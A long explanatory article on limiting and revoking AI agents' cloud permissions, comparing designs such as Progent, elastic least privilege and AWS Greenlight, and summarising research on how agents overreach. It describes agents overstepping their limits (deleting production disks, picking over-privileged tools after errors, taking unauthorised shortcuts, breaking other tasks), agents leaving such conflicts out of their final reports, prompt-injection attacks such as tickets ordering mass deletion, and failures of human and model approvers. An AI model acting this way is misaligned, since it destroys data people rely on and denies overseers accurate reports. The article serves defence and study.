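None of these responses is fast enough for an agent that deletes all 40 disks in 8 seconds, since AWS's allowance for policy propagation alone is about 30 seconds. A program that all the agent's requests pass through, such as a credential broker, could refuse the next request immediately because it doesn't have to wait for a policy to propagate. It would still need a rule that detects the fault in time.

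### What to check after the cut

AC-12 expects a session's processes to end with it, but withdrawing a credential doesn't undo what the agent has already set in motion. A defender should look for six kinds of leftovers:

- Running jobs. A backup or a copy that the agent requested continues. Some jobs on AWS have their own "user background sessions", which AWS's *Viewing and ending your active session* shows how to find by job.
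- Schedules. A nightly job or a function with its own role runs again tomorrow, whatever happens to the agent's role today.
- New identities and keys. Google Cloud recommends searching for service account keys, user accounts and SSH keys created during the incident. An SSH key lets its holder log in to a machine directly, so disabling the agent's cloud identity doesn't affect it.
- Changed policies. The agent may have widened another role, edited a trust policy, or labeled a production disk "test", which leaves the disk exposed to the next agent.
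- Other agents. An agent that the first one started may have its own credential and may never learn that its task is over. The source identity in AWS's logs or the delegation records in Google Cloud's can reveal it.
- Half-finished changes. The agent may have detached a disk without deleting it, or switched off one server before starting its replacement.

Google Cloud's *Account has leaked credentials* also lists unfamiliar machines and snapshots as things to look for. A snapshot is a copy of a disk, so an unexplained one may mean someone was preparing to take the data.

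A search for keys the agent created is reliable only once the cutoff has taken full effect. Leon cites the researcher Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS keys could still create new credentials for about 4 seconds. A defender who lists the keys immediately after deleting one could miss a new key that the agent creates with the deleted one a second later.

### The order of the response

For an agent with its own role, a sound order is:

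1. Deny everything to the agent's role, or disable its service account. If someone is sitting at the machine, that person should stop the agent's program at the same moment.
2. Stop renewal. Revoke refresh tokens, disable permanent keys, and remove whatever lets the launching program take on the role.
3. Stop the agent's program if it is still running, along with any agents it started. Keep the conversation and the logs, which may show what the agent was trying to do.
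4. Wait until the longest propagation delay has passed, then send a harmless request with the old credential to confirm that the cloud refuses it.
5. Search for the leftovers, and remove or disable those that nobody can explain.
6. Repair half-finished changes and restore lost data.
7. Give the agent a new, narrower role and new credentials. On Google Cloud, leave the old account disabled until its tokens have expired.

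The denial comes before dealing with the keys because an open session doesn't need them. It also comes before the investigation because an agent with working credentials can make changes faster than a person can list them. If a thief may control Dana's laptop, someone has to clean it before she signs in again. Google Cloud warns that the thief could otherwise copy her new tokens too.

If Dana was using the same role as the agent, her own commands will fail after the cutoff until she deletes her stored credentials, because AWS's command-line tool keeps them until they expire. The person on duty needs permission to change the role's policies, so the company should rehearse the procedure with a disposable agent to check for that permission before an incident.

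### When an abrupt stop does damage

Cutting off the disk agent between two deletions leaves 3 disks deleted and 5 waiting, which harms nobody. Stopping other tasks partway can be worse than letting them continue. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, documentation for a product that manages employees' accounts, warns that long operations fail if Microsoft's system revokes the product's access partway through. AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work when an administrator revokes a role's sessions.

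Restoring access after a mistaken cutoff can also take time. According to Microsoft, after an administrator re-enables a user, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

If the agent is destroying data, or if a thief may have its credential, the company should accept this damage and cut access at once. If the agent is merely stuck or has exceeded its time limit while moving a database, the company should usually supervise it until it reaches a point where the service works. A narrower denial can help here, such as one that blocks deletion and policy changes but still lets the agent start the new server.

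Before an agent starts a long task, the company should write down which steps are safe to interrupt, since this is hard to work out under pressure. It should also write down who may order an immediate stop and how to finish the work by hand. The agent's program can make finishing by hand easier by recording each completed step outside the agent's own machine, so that a person can see where the agent stopped.

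## Who decides what an agent may do when its task is not known in advance?

The company could write tight limits for the disk agent because it knew the task in advance. Suppose Dana now uses one agent for whatever comes up. On Monday it deletes unused test disks, on Tuesday it restores a production disk from a backup, and on Wednesday it finds out why last month's bill was so high. A role broad enough for all three tasks lets the agent damage production disks on Wednesday, when it only has to read bills. If the role covers only Monday's task, the agent either can't do Tuesday's or has to keep asking Dana for permission.

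An agent's permissions can far exceed what a single task needs. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), an older kind of GitHub access token lets a coding agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarize one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two of those tools, both read-only.

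### Permissions that nobody uses

Companies tend to choose the wide role. In 2023 Microsoft reported that the identities it analyzed across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure and a 2022 study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, which found that 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Microsoft published its figure in a post about new features of its own access-management product, and both studies predate most companies' use of agents.

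More recent figures show how much people allow coding agents to do on their own machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. It reports that 5% had a rule that allowed every command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. These figures measure what users grant, not what goes unused, so they don't update the 1% figure. They do suggest that people still grant broad permissions when they can't predict what an agent will need.

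### What people do with approval prompts

A narrow role avoids this, but then someone has to approve each exception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

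The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers may be more careful with real systems. Anthropic was replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it also had a reason to welcome the result. Still, we would expect the decline over a session if repeated prompts wear down attention.

Users rejected 39% of an agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, but they are also easier to judge. Dana is more likely to notice a mistake in one list of 8 disks than in 8 separate prompts with one disk number each.

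Some users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If a company gives its agents narrow permissions and constant prompts, users may therefore disable the checks and leave the agents with wide permissions.

### Trimming a role from its logs

Cloud providers log which permissions an identity uses, so an administrator can start with a wide role and remove whatever the agent hasn't used for some months. This takes little work, and nobody has to predict which permissions the agent will need. It works well for an agent that does the same job every night.

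Trimming works less well for Dana's agent. Suppose its role has 1,000 permissions, and over three months it does ten kinds of task, each needing 5 permissions that the others don't. Trimming cuts the role to 50 permissions, a 95% reduction, but during any one task the agent still holds 45 permissions it doesn't need, or 90% of the trimmed role. Trimming can't reduce the role further because the logs include the permissions used for all ten kinds of task.

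The logs also record what the agent did, whether or not it should have. If it has been reading stored passwords each time it checks a bill, permission to read them will look necessary. Parkinson and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's repeated requests for a permission show that the work calls for it, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time.

Trimming can also leave an agent with too few permissions, because it removes ones the agent needs but rarely uses. If Dana's agent restores a disk only once a year, after trimming it will lack permission to do so when a disk fails.

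### Temporary elevation

Temporary elevation, also called just-in-time access, suits such rare needs. The agent normally holds few permissions. When it has to restore a disk, it requests a wider role that expires after, say, 30 minutes. The access system grants the request automatically, passes it to a person or refuses it, depending on how sensitive the role is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol recommends a similar approach for agents' tokens, which should start with minimal permissions and gain more when needed.

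If the agent restores one disk a week and each restore takes 30 minutes, it holds the wider role for 0.3% of the week. A thief who copies the agent's credential at a random moment will almost never get that role. But an injected instruction can make the agent request the role at any time, so the protection then depends on whoever approves the request.

The wider role can also permit more than the task needs. An agent that needs to restore disk 17 gets a role that can restore any disk, unless somebody has prepared a role for disk 17 alone. A closer fit requires a person or a system to write a policy for each task.

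### Rules that people write in advance

Dana can't write a policy by hand for every request, but an administrator can write general rules once. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAGENT, a system that uses such rules. People label every tool, agent and database with attributes that matter for security, and write rules about which sequences of actions to allow, block or refer to the user. A rule could, for example, block outgoing messages once the agent has read private data.

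No attack succeeded against SEAGENT in the benchmarks its designers used, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In an older design called IsolateGPT, a language model plans which isolated tools a request needs. IsolateGPT lowered the task completion rate by up to 34% in the same tests.

Ji and colleagues assume, however, that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile text prompts it to. The agent at PocketOS did so without such a prompt, and their tests don't cover such cases. They also define an excess as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's request, and acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. SEAGENT's rules don't depend on that set because they are the same for every task, but this also means they can't allow a restore for one task and forbid it for another.

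### Progent: a model writes the policy and a solver checks the changes

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each task. Progent is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against that policy. Applied to the disk task, it could work like this:

1. The model reads Dana's request and the list of available tools, but no outside text. It writes a policy that lets the agent list disks and read their labels and usage records. Progent blocks every call that no rule allows.
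2. The agent lists the disks. The model now knows that the test disks are numbers 1 to 8, and proposes a rule that allows the agent to delete them.
3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one did not, so Progent asks for approval, and Dana gives it.
4. The usage records show that disk 5 is in use. The model proposes to remove it from the rule. The solver finds that this allows nothing new, so Progent applies the change at once.
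5. The agent reads an old ticket with an injected instruction to delete every disk. If the instruction fools the model, it proposes a rule that covers all 40 disks. The solver detects the extension, Progent asks Dana, and she refuses.
6. If the agent tries to delete disk 17 anyway, Progent blocks the call and tells the agent why, so that it can continue with the rest of the task.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that a policy *P* allows. Progent applies a new policy *P*′ without asking only if

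*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Exchanging one permission for another counts as an extension, even if the number of permissions stays the same. Between approvals, the agent can lose permissions but not gain any, regardless of how capable the model is, what it has read, or what it writes.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks in which agents encounter injected instructions. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office work and team chat, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

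The 1.0% comes from a setting in which Progent approved every extension automatically. It therefore shows how well the model wrote policies, and says little about the guarantee, which matters only if someone can refuse. Other settings gave these results on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| The model's first policy, never changed | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, every extension approved | 1.0% |
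| A person reviews the first policy and every extension | 0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. Only 6% of later changes were extensions, so a person would have to approve few of them.

The improvement is smaller for models that already resist injection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and Progent's designers doubt that a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

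### Other sources for the policy

MiniScope uses an algorithm to choose an agent's permissions. The algorithm builds a hierarchy from the OAuth permissions that online services publish, where a broad permission includes narrower ones. As *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out, least privilege then doesn't depend on a handwritten policy. When several combinations of permissions would work, MiniScope chooses the one that minimizes an objective function.

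*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out a problem with this last step: a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. For example, Dana's agent could find out which disks are unused from monitoring data or from billing records. Access to either is enough, and neither permission includes the other. Which one is "least" depends on whether the company would rather expose its monitoring data or its billing records. An algorithm can choose between them only if somebody has already rated how harmful each exposure would be.

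*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes setting an agent's limits from the wording of its task. The paper argues that an ordinary OAuth permission covers a kind of operation, such as making transfers, even when the user only wants to send $100 to Bob. Under PAuth, that request authorizes only that transfer. If the agent attempts a call that the request doesn't cover, PAuth alerts the user before forbidding it.

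This works best when the request is specific. "Delete the unused test disks" doesn't specify which disks to delete. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which describes the same system, recommends that the agent work out what such phrases refer to before it submits the task, to avoid interrupting the user later. Dana's agent would first look up the disks and then submit "delete disks 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8". Someone still has to check that list, because the agent compiled it.

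Conseca also has a model write a policy for each task, but according to Shi and colleagues, it lacks Progent's exact check on what the model writes. AgenTRIM filters the agent's tools again at each step, so a tool needed only at the start isn't available later.

| Design | Who or what sets the limits | What happens when the limits are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SEAGENT | People, through labels and general rules | The same mistake affects every task until someone corrects the rule |
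| MiniScope | An algorithm, from published permissions and costs | The agent holds a permission that the task doesn't need |
| AgenTRIM | A filter that runs at each step | The agent lacks a tool it needs, or keeps one it doesn't |
| PAuth | The text of the task | The user gets an alert about a missing operation, but a badly worded task can authorize the wrong one |
| Conseca | A model | The system enforces the model's mistake |
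| Progent | A model, with a solver that checks changes | A mistake in the first policy takes effect, but a later extension needs approval |

### How well models write permissions

Three of these designs rely on a model or an algorithm to determine what a task needs, so its accuracy matters. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, by Yan, Weng and colleagues, tests how well models do this with a benchmark called AuthBench (unrelated to PAuth's benchmark of the same name). A model receives one of 120 realistic command-line tasks and a description of the machine. Before work begins, it must state which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the answer key. Programs test whether the agent can finish the task with those permissions and whether an attack still works.

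Leading models left out permissions that the task required and also granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. A company could correct a model that only grants too many permissions, or only too few, by telling it to be more or less careful. That doesn't help when the same model omits a file the program needs and grants access to a password file.

More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It made each model fail more consistently in its own way. Some wrote broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight policies that broke the task. Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates carrying out the task and lists everything it would access, then reviews each entry critically. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and made attacks less successful for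 every model tested.

Training can help too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to write permissions for the sub-agents it delegates to. In one example, the agent has to decide whether a reported change to a property boundary is justified. The untrained model gave the legal sub-agent the whole document folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it one file and one tool. The trained model completed all five rounds of the task, and the untrained model completed four. A single example with five rounds can't show that narrower permissions improve results, but they didn't worsen results here.

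### A price on permissions

In all these designs, the agent finds out about a limit when it runs into it. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which would instead show the agent what each permission costs so that it can choose a lower-cost way to do the task. The proposal includes an illustrative simulation.

The owner gives the agent a small baseline of permissions, which cost nothing, and an outer limit beyond which it can't go. In between, the agent can borrow permissions and pays for them from a budget that refills over time. A separate program, the issuer, grants the permissions and keeps the accounts, so the agent can't cheat. The cost per minute is

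*s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

where the sum runs over all the extra permissions the agent holds.

- *w* is the power of a permission. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9.
- *h* makes repeated requests more expensive. It is 1 for the first request, rises with each further one and falls back as time passes.
- *s* rises as the agent approaches a combination of properties that the company has forbidden.

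The example forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change things outside, a restriction known as the rule of two. If *φ* is the share of these three properties that the session already has, then

*s* = 1/(1 − *φ*)

*s* is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives the permission back, because the agent has already read the data.

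Every extra permission expires after at most *L*/*w*. If *L* is 60 minutes, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes, a write permission for up to 20 and an administrative permission for less than 7. It can return any of them early to save money.

Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent has already read public comments, which are untrusted input, so *s* starts at 1.5. It borrows permission to read the code and spends 6 minutes finding the fault. Then it borrows permission to write, which lets it make external changes and raises *s* to 3. This is its second request in 6 minutes, so *h* for the write permission is about 1.22. The agent fixes the build in another 6 minutes and returns both permissions.

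| Time | Permissions held | Cost per minute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 minutes | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| Next 6 minutes | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Whole task | | | 93 |

An agent that borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would accumulate 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in all. Most of the difference comes from returning the permissions on time. If this agent had also returned them after 12 minutes, its total would have been 144, so returning them on time accounts for 96 units of the difference and waiting to request write access accounts for the other 51.

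The budget also limits how much extra power an agent can hold, even if it ignores the prices. Let *e* be the total weight of its extra permissions at a given moment, *b* the budget at the start, *r* the refill per minute and Δ any additional credit that the owner approves. Over *T* minutes,

∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b* + *r* × *T* + Δ

This holds because the agent can't use more units than it has, and because *s* and *h* are never below 1, so each minute uses at least *e* units. In the example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 units in one hour. That would be enough to hold a single write permission for 300 minutes, ignoring the lease limits and the length of the hour. Delays in withdrawing permissions can push actual use slightly above the limit.

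The limit does little to prevent harm that happens quickly. If permission to delete disks has a weight of 3, holding it for the 8 seconds needed to delete all 40 disks uses 0.4 of the 900 units. Parkinson and colleagues recognize this and recommend that the company forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one.

Their simulation of an attack supports the same conclusion. An injected instruction tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. Before the budget runs out, the agent borrows read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is plenty of time to read them. The forbidden combination prevents the leak by stopping the agent from publishing anything after it has read private data. The budget helps mainly because the owner receives one strange request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 ordinary-looking requests.

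The designers chose the numbers in these examples to illustrate the model's behavior, so the comparison of 93 with 240 is not a measured result. It is not yet known whether agents would respond to the prices, and the designers propose an experiment that compares prices alone with prices backed by an enforced budget. The guarantees also require that every credential the agent can reach come from the issuer, because a forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS, has no price or lease.

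### AWS Greenlight

AWS released a preview of a related service, Greenlight, on December 1, 2026. A company describes its rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight turns them into formal ones. According to HeadTopics' *AWS、AIエージェントのルール違反を自動推論で防ぐ「AWS Greenlight」をプレビュー公開* (2026), it checks them with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove or disprove statements, and blocks any tool call that would break a rule. Inside IT reports that Greenlight can also derive rules from business processes, security policies and agents' past behavior, and that it enforces them outside the environment where the agent runs.

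A year earlier, AWS had announced Policy, a feature of its AgentCore service that blocks unauthorized actions from outside the agent's code, according to AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025). Greenlight adds help with writing the rules and a logical check on them.

TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that Greenlight's accuracy makes agents trustworthy even for high-stakes tasks such as moving money. A proof can establish that a tool call obeys a rule, but not that the rule matches what the company meant. If Dana writes "never delete disks that are in use" and the formal rule treats any disk not attached to a server as unused, Greenlight would apply the rule correctly and let the agent delete a detached disk that holds the only copy of last year's orders. Like roles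 trimmed from logs, rules derived from past behavior can also incorporate an agent's bad habits.

### Can a manipulated model loosen its own limits?

An instruction that fools the agent may also fool the model that writes its policy, especially if both read the same ticket. The model would then grant whatever permissions the attack needs, and the cloud would allow the attack because the policy permits it.

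A model can write the limits before it reads anything untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts what the task will need before it sees any repository text or tool output, and a program turns the prediction into a limit for the whole task. Sub-agents can receive only part of what that limit allows. Progent's 2.5% result with an unchanged first policy suggests this works well against injection. But the prediction can be wrong, because nobody knows at that point which disks are unused or which file broke the build.

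Progent answers this objection by letting limits narrow automatically but widen only with approval, so a manipulated model can't gain a permission unnoticed. But an injected instruction could still do harm by making the model remove a permission that the agent needs halfway through restoring a disk, which would have the same effect as cutting the agent off at a bad moment.

The harder problem is that Progent leaves the decision to whoever approves the extension. In Progent's tests, a reviewer who checked every extension stopped all the attacks, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through about six out of seven dangerous commands. Dana would probably do better than the testers, because Progent would send her few requests and a request to delete 32 more disks is easier to judge than a line of code. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the explanation she sees from facts available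 to the issuer, such as the task and the permissions requested, since the agent's own explanation may come from the attacker.

A second model can also approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools, so an instruction injected into a file can't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. Anthropic reported in March that, in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

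In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approving model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The check has also caught a cloud permissions mistake at Anthropic, where an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and Claude selected a role with full administrative control of the account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

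Unclear requests, like attackers, can lead to bad limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on unclear instructions. The agents mostly guessed instead of failing or stopping, and they crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A model that writes a policy from the same unclear request also has to guess, and if its first policy is too broad, rules about later extensions won't correct it. Shi and colleagues list ambiguous requests among Progent's limitations.

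For this reason, Progent and elastic least privilege both include an outer limit that people set and no model can change. On AWS, the company can put this limit in the agent's role and have the launching program turn the model's policy into a session policy, which can only narrow the role. The role for Dana's agent could let it delete test disks, create disks from backups and read bills, but never delete a production disk. A model would decide which of these permissions the agent gets on a given day. If the model wrongly allowed all of them on Wednesday, when the agent was supposed to read the bill, the agent could delete 8 test disks but none of the 32 production disks.

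## What can still go wrong within correctly set permissions?

Suppose the company has set every limit correctly, so the agent's role lets it delete only the eight test disks, its session ends with the task, and it can't read any other credential. The agent can still delete disk 5, which a colleague needs, because the role covers that disk along with the seven unused ones. The agent chooses what to do within its permissions, and several research groups have measured how well agents choose.

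### Choosing more power than the task needs

An agent often has several permitted ways to do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents pick the least powerful one. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with one request and six tools that can each do the job. Three are ordinary tools, and three have more power than the job needs. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. An ordinary tool does this through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while a more powerful one writes directly to the employee database and skips those checks.

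The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a failure if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Infrastructure tasks, which include cloud work, had some of the highest failure rates for several models. They were the worst category for DeepSeek-v3.2, at 46.4%, and even for the very cautious Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 7.1%.

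Errors made the agents much more likely to choose a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that behaves well in a trial may therefore behave worse during an outage, when requests fail for reasons unrelated to permissions.

Ordinary safety training did not solve this. Yang and colleagues tested two small models trained to refuse harmful requests. Both refused far more such requests after the training, but one used excess power only slightly less often, and the other's rate of using it rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

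They then trained three small Qwen models for restraint. The models first imitated examples in which an agent compares the tools' permissions and keeps trying the ordinary ones after an error. The second stage rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for turning to powerful ones too early. The failure rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the best of the three models reached 18.9%. All three kept at least 95% of their scores on general tests. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test scenarios, so these results don't show that the restraint carries over to other kinds of tools.

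### Telling the agent how powerful its tools are

Most companies use a model that someone else trained, so they need a remedy that works without training. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving agents information or instructions about privilege would help. In October 2026, the researchers ran the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, for a total of 27,456 runs. In some runs, a note at the end of each tool's description gave its class (read, write or administer) and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. In others, the agent was told to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most.

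| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with ordinary tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Notes on privilege | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Notes stating each tool's privilege halved the agent's early use of powerful tools, a drop of 19.3 points, but hardly changed how often it eventually used one. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then escalated, although a second call to any of them would have worked. It retried more often when it was given the instruction as well as the notes. None of the models improved when the notes gave each tool's response time instead of its privilege, so the benefit came from the privilege information.

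Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks without notes or an instruction. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, but the owner of a production database might well prefer that the model stop.

A company could add such notes to the tools on its own MCP server in an afternoon. Parkinson and colleagues warn that the notes must come from a source that the agent's input can't change, because an agent that follows correct notes may also follow false ones.

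### Vague requests

Agents also have more trouble staying within limits when the request is vague. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skills, written modules that tell an agent how to do a kind of task and what lies outside it. The benchmark covers email, online shops and files, and sorts skills and tools into five privilege levels hidden from the model. In 600 requests, a model had to choose the least powerful skill that could handle the task. In another 1,543, it received a skill with its full documentation and had to choose tools within that skill's limits.

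The ten models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool choices. They chose the wrong skill at most 16.7% of the time when the request made clear what authority was needed, but at least 75.3% of the time when its wording suggested a wider scope than the user needed. They also failed on at least 75% of the tool choices in which a broader tool required fewer inputs.

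These rates need careful reading because the tool-choice test counts even one harmless, unnecessary tool as excess privilege, and the models only named tools without running them. Li and colleagues conclude that models err toward too much power, but their failure rate excludes answers with too little power. Such answers made up another 29% for Qwen 3.6-Max, which had the lowest failure rate on tools. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that models grant too much and too little at once.

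Dana can reduce the problem by making a narrower request. "Delete test disks that no server has used for 30 days" leaves less open to interpretation than "clean up our storage".

### Newer tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Yang and Li's groups tested, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models may not behave better, though. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) presents 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeds what the user authorized. Among 13 models, the ones that completed the most tasks took the shortcut in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick took it in only 3%, but mostly because it accomplished little, completing just 27% of the tasks.

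For 86% of the tasks Cao and colleagues analyzed, at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary, so the shortcuts were mostly avoidable. They call the benchmark a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents cross boundaries in practice. Human reviewers checked a sample of 20 tasks and found the permitted way feasible in only 70%. The study included none of the newest models, and its only Anthropic model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

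Agents look much safer on tasks that aren't designed to tempt them. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights over real servers and asked them to repair or set up systems. The models included Claude Opus 5. The researchers reviewed the logs with another model's help and flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, or about one in 600.

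The agents' repairs passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 38.9% of the checks on whether the agents had removed what they no longer needed. The test was small, with only 12 tasks, but it suggests that an agent with correct permissions is more likely to leave something behind than to destroy something. This is another reason to search for leftovers after a session ends.

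### Permissions that are dangerous together

Permissions that look harmless separately can allow harm in combination. Suppose an agent is allowed to read a company's bills, read support tickets and reply to them. A stranger could submit a ticket instructing the agent to paste customer names from the bills into its reply, and the agent's permissions would allow every step.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the restriction used as the example of elastic least privilege. Under this rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

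Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send messages only after a person has checked them. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

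The disk agent has all three, because it reads tickets, has access to the company's account and deletes disks. Splitting the task into a read-only search and a separate deletion session satisfies the rule only if the deletion session reads no tickets and starts with an empty context. Otherwise, text from the search could still influence it. The deletion session should receive only a list of disk numbers that someone has checked.

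The rule covers data the agent doesn't need as well as data it does. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models tested fetched more private data than the request required, and vague requests were again the strongest predictor. An agent that reads bills it doesn't need has that private data for the rest of its session.

Meta says the rule is no substitute for least privilege and does not cover an agent's own mistakes. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent may have had only the two properties that the rule allows, since nothing in Crane's account suggests that it had read an attacker's text.

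### A permitted action on the wrong object

Disk 5 is a different problem because the agent is allowed to delete test disks but doesn't know that a colleague depends on this one. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such conflicts in 268 cases where the agent's task needs something that another task is already using. In one, an agent has to install a package but the disk is full, so it empties the downloads folder, where another agent has just saved a large dataset.

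Xie and colleagues ran 17 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and broke an existing one. An instruction not to affect existing tasks made this less common but didn't prevent it entirely. In 31.9% of the runs where the agent succeeded this way, it mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it in its final report. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped a program that was using a graphics processor, then reported only that its own training job was running.

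Every case contained a conflict by design, so the 44.5% doesn't measure how often conflicts arise. The missing reports matter more for the disk task, because if the agent deletes disk 5 and reports "all unused test disks deleted", Dana has no reason to look for a mistake. The company should give her the list of deleted disks from the cloud's logs instead of relying on the agent's report.

Conflicts can arise over purchases as well as disks and processors. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The vendor is familiar and the payment is small, so the agent's spending limits would let it pay for a renewal. But nobody asked it to commit the company to a new contract.

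### A permitted action too many times

An agent can also do harm by using a normally harmless permission too many times. Suppose it is allowed to create disks from backups so that it can restore a lost one. If it gets stuck in a loop and creates 5 disks a second, it will have created 6,000 after 20 minutes. At $10 a month for each disk, that would add $60,000 to the monthly bill. OpenAI lists such runaway execution among the failures that companies should test for, and says the limits on it must be enforceable.

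A quota can cap the number of actions in an agent run, their rate, or the money spent. The cap has to be in a program that the agent can't change, such as the one that forwards its requests to the cloud. A quota for the whole account is usually a poor fit because it has to leave room for everyone else's work.

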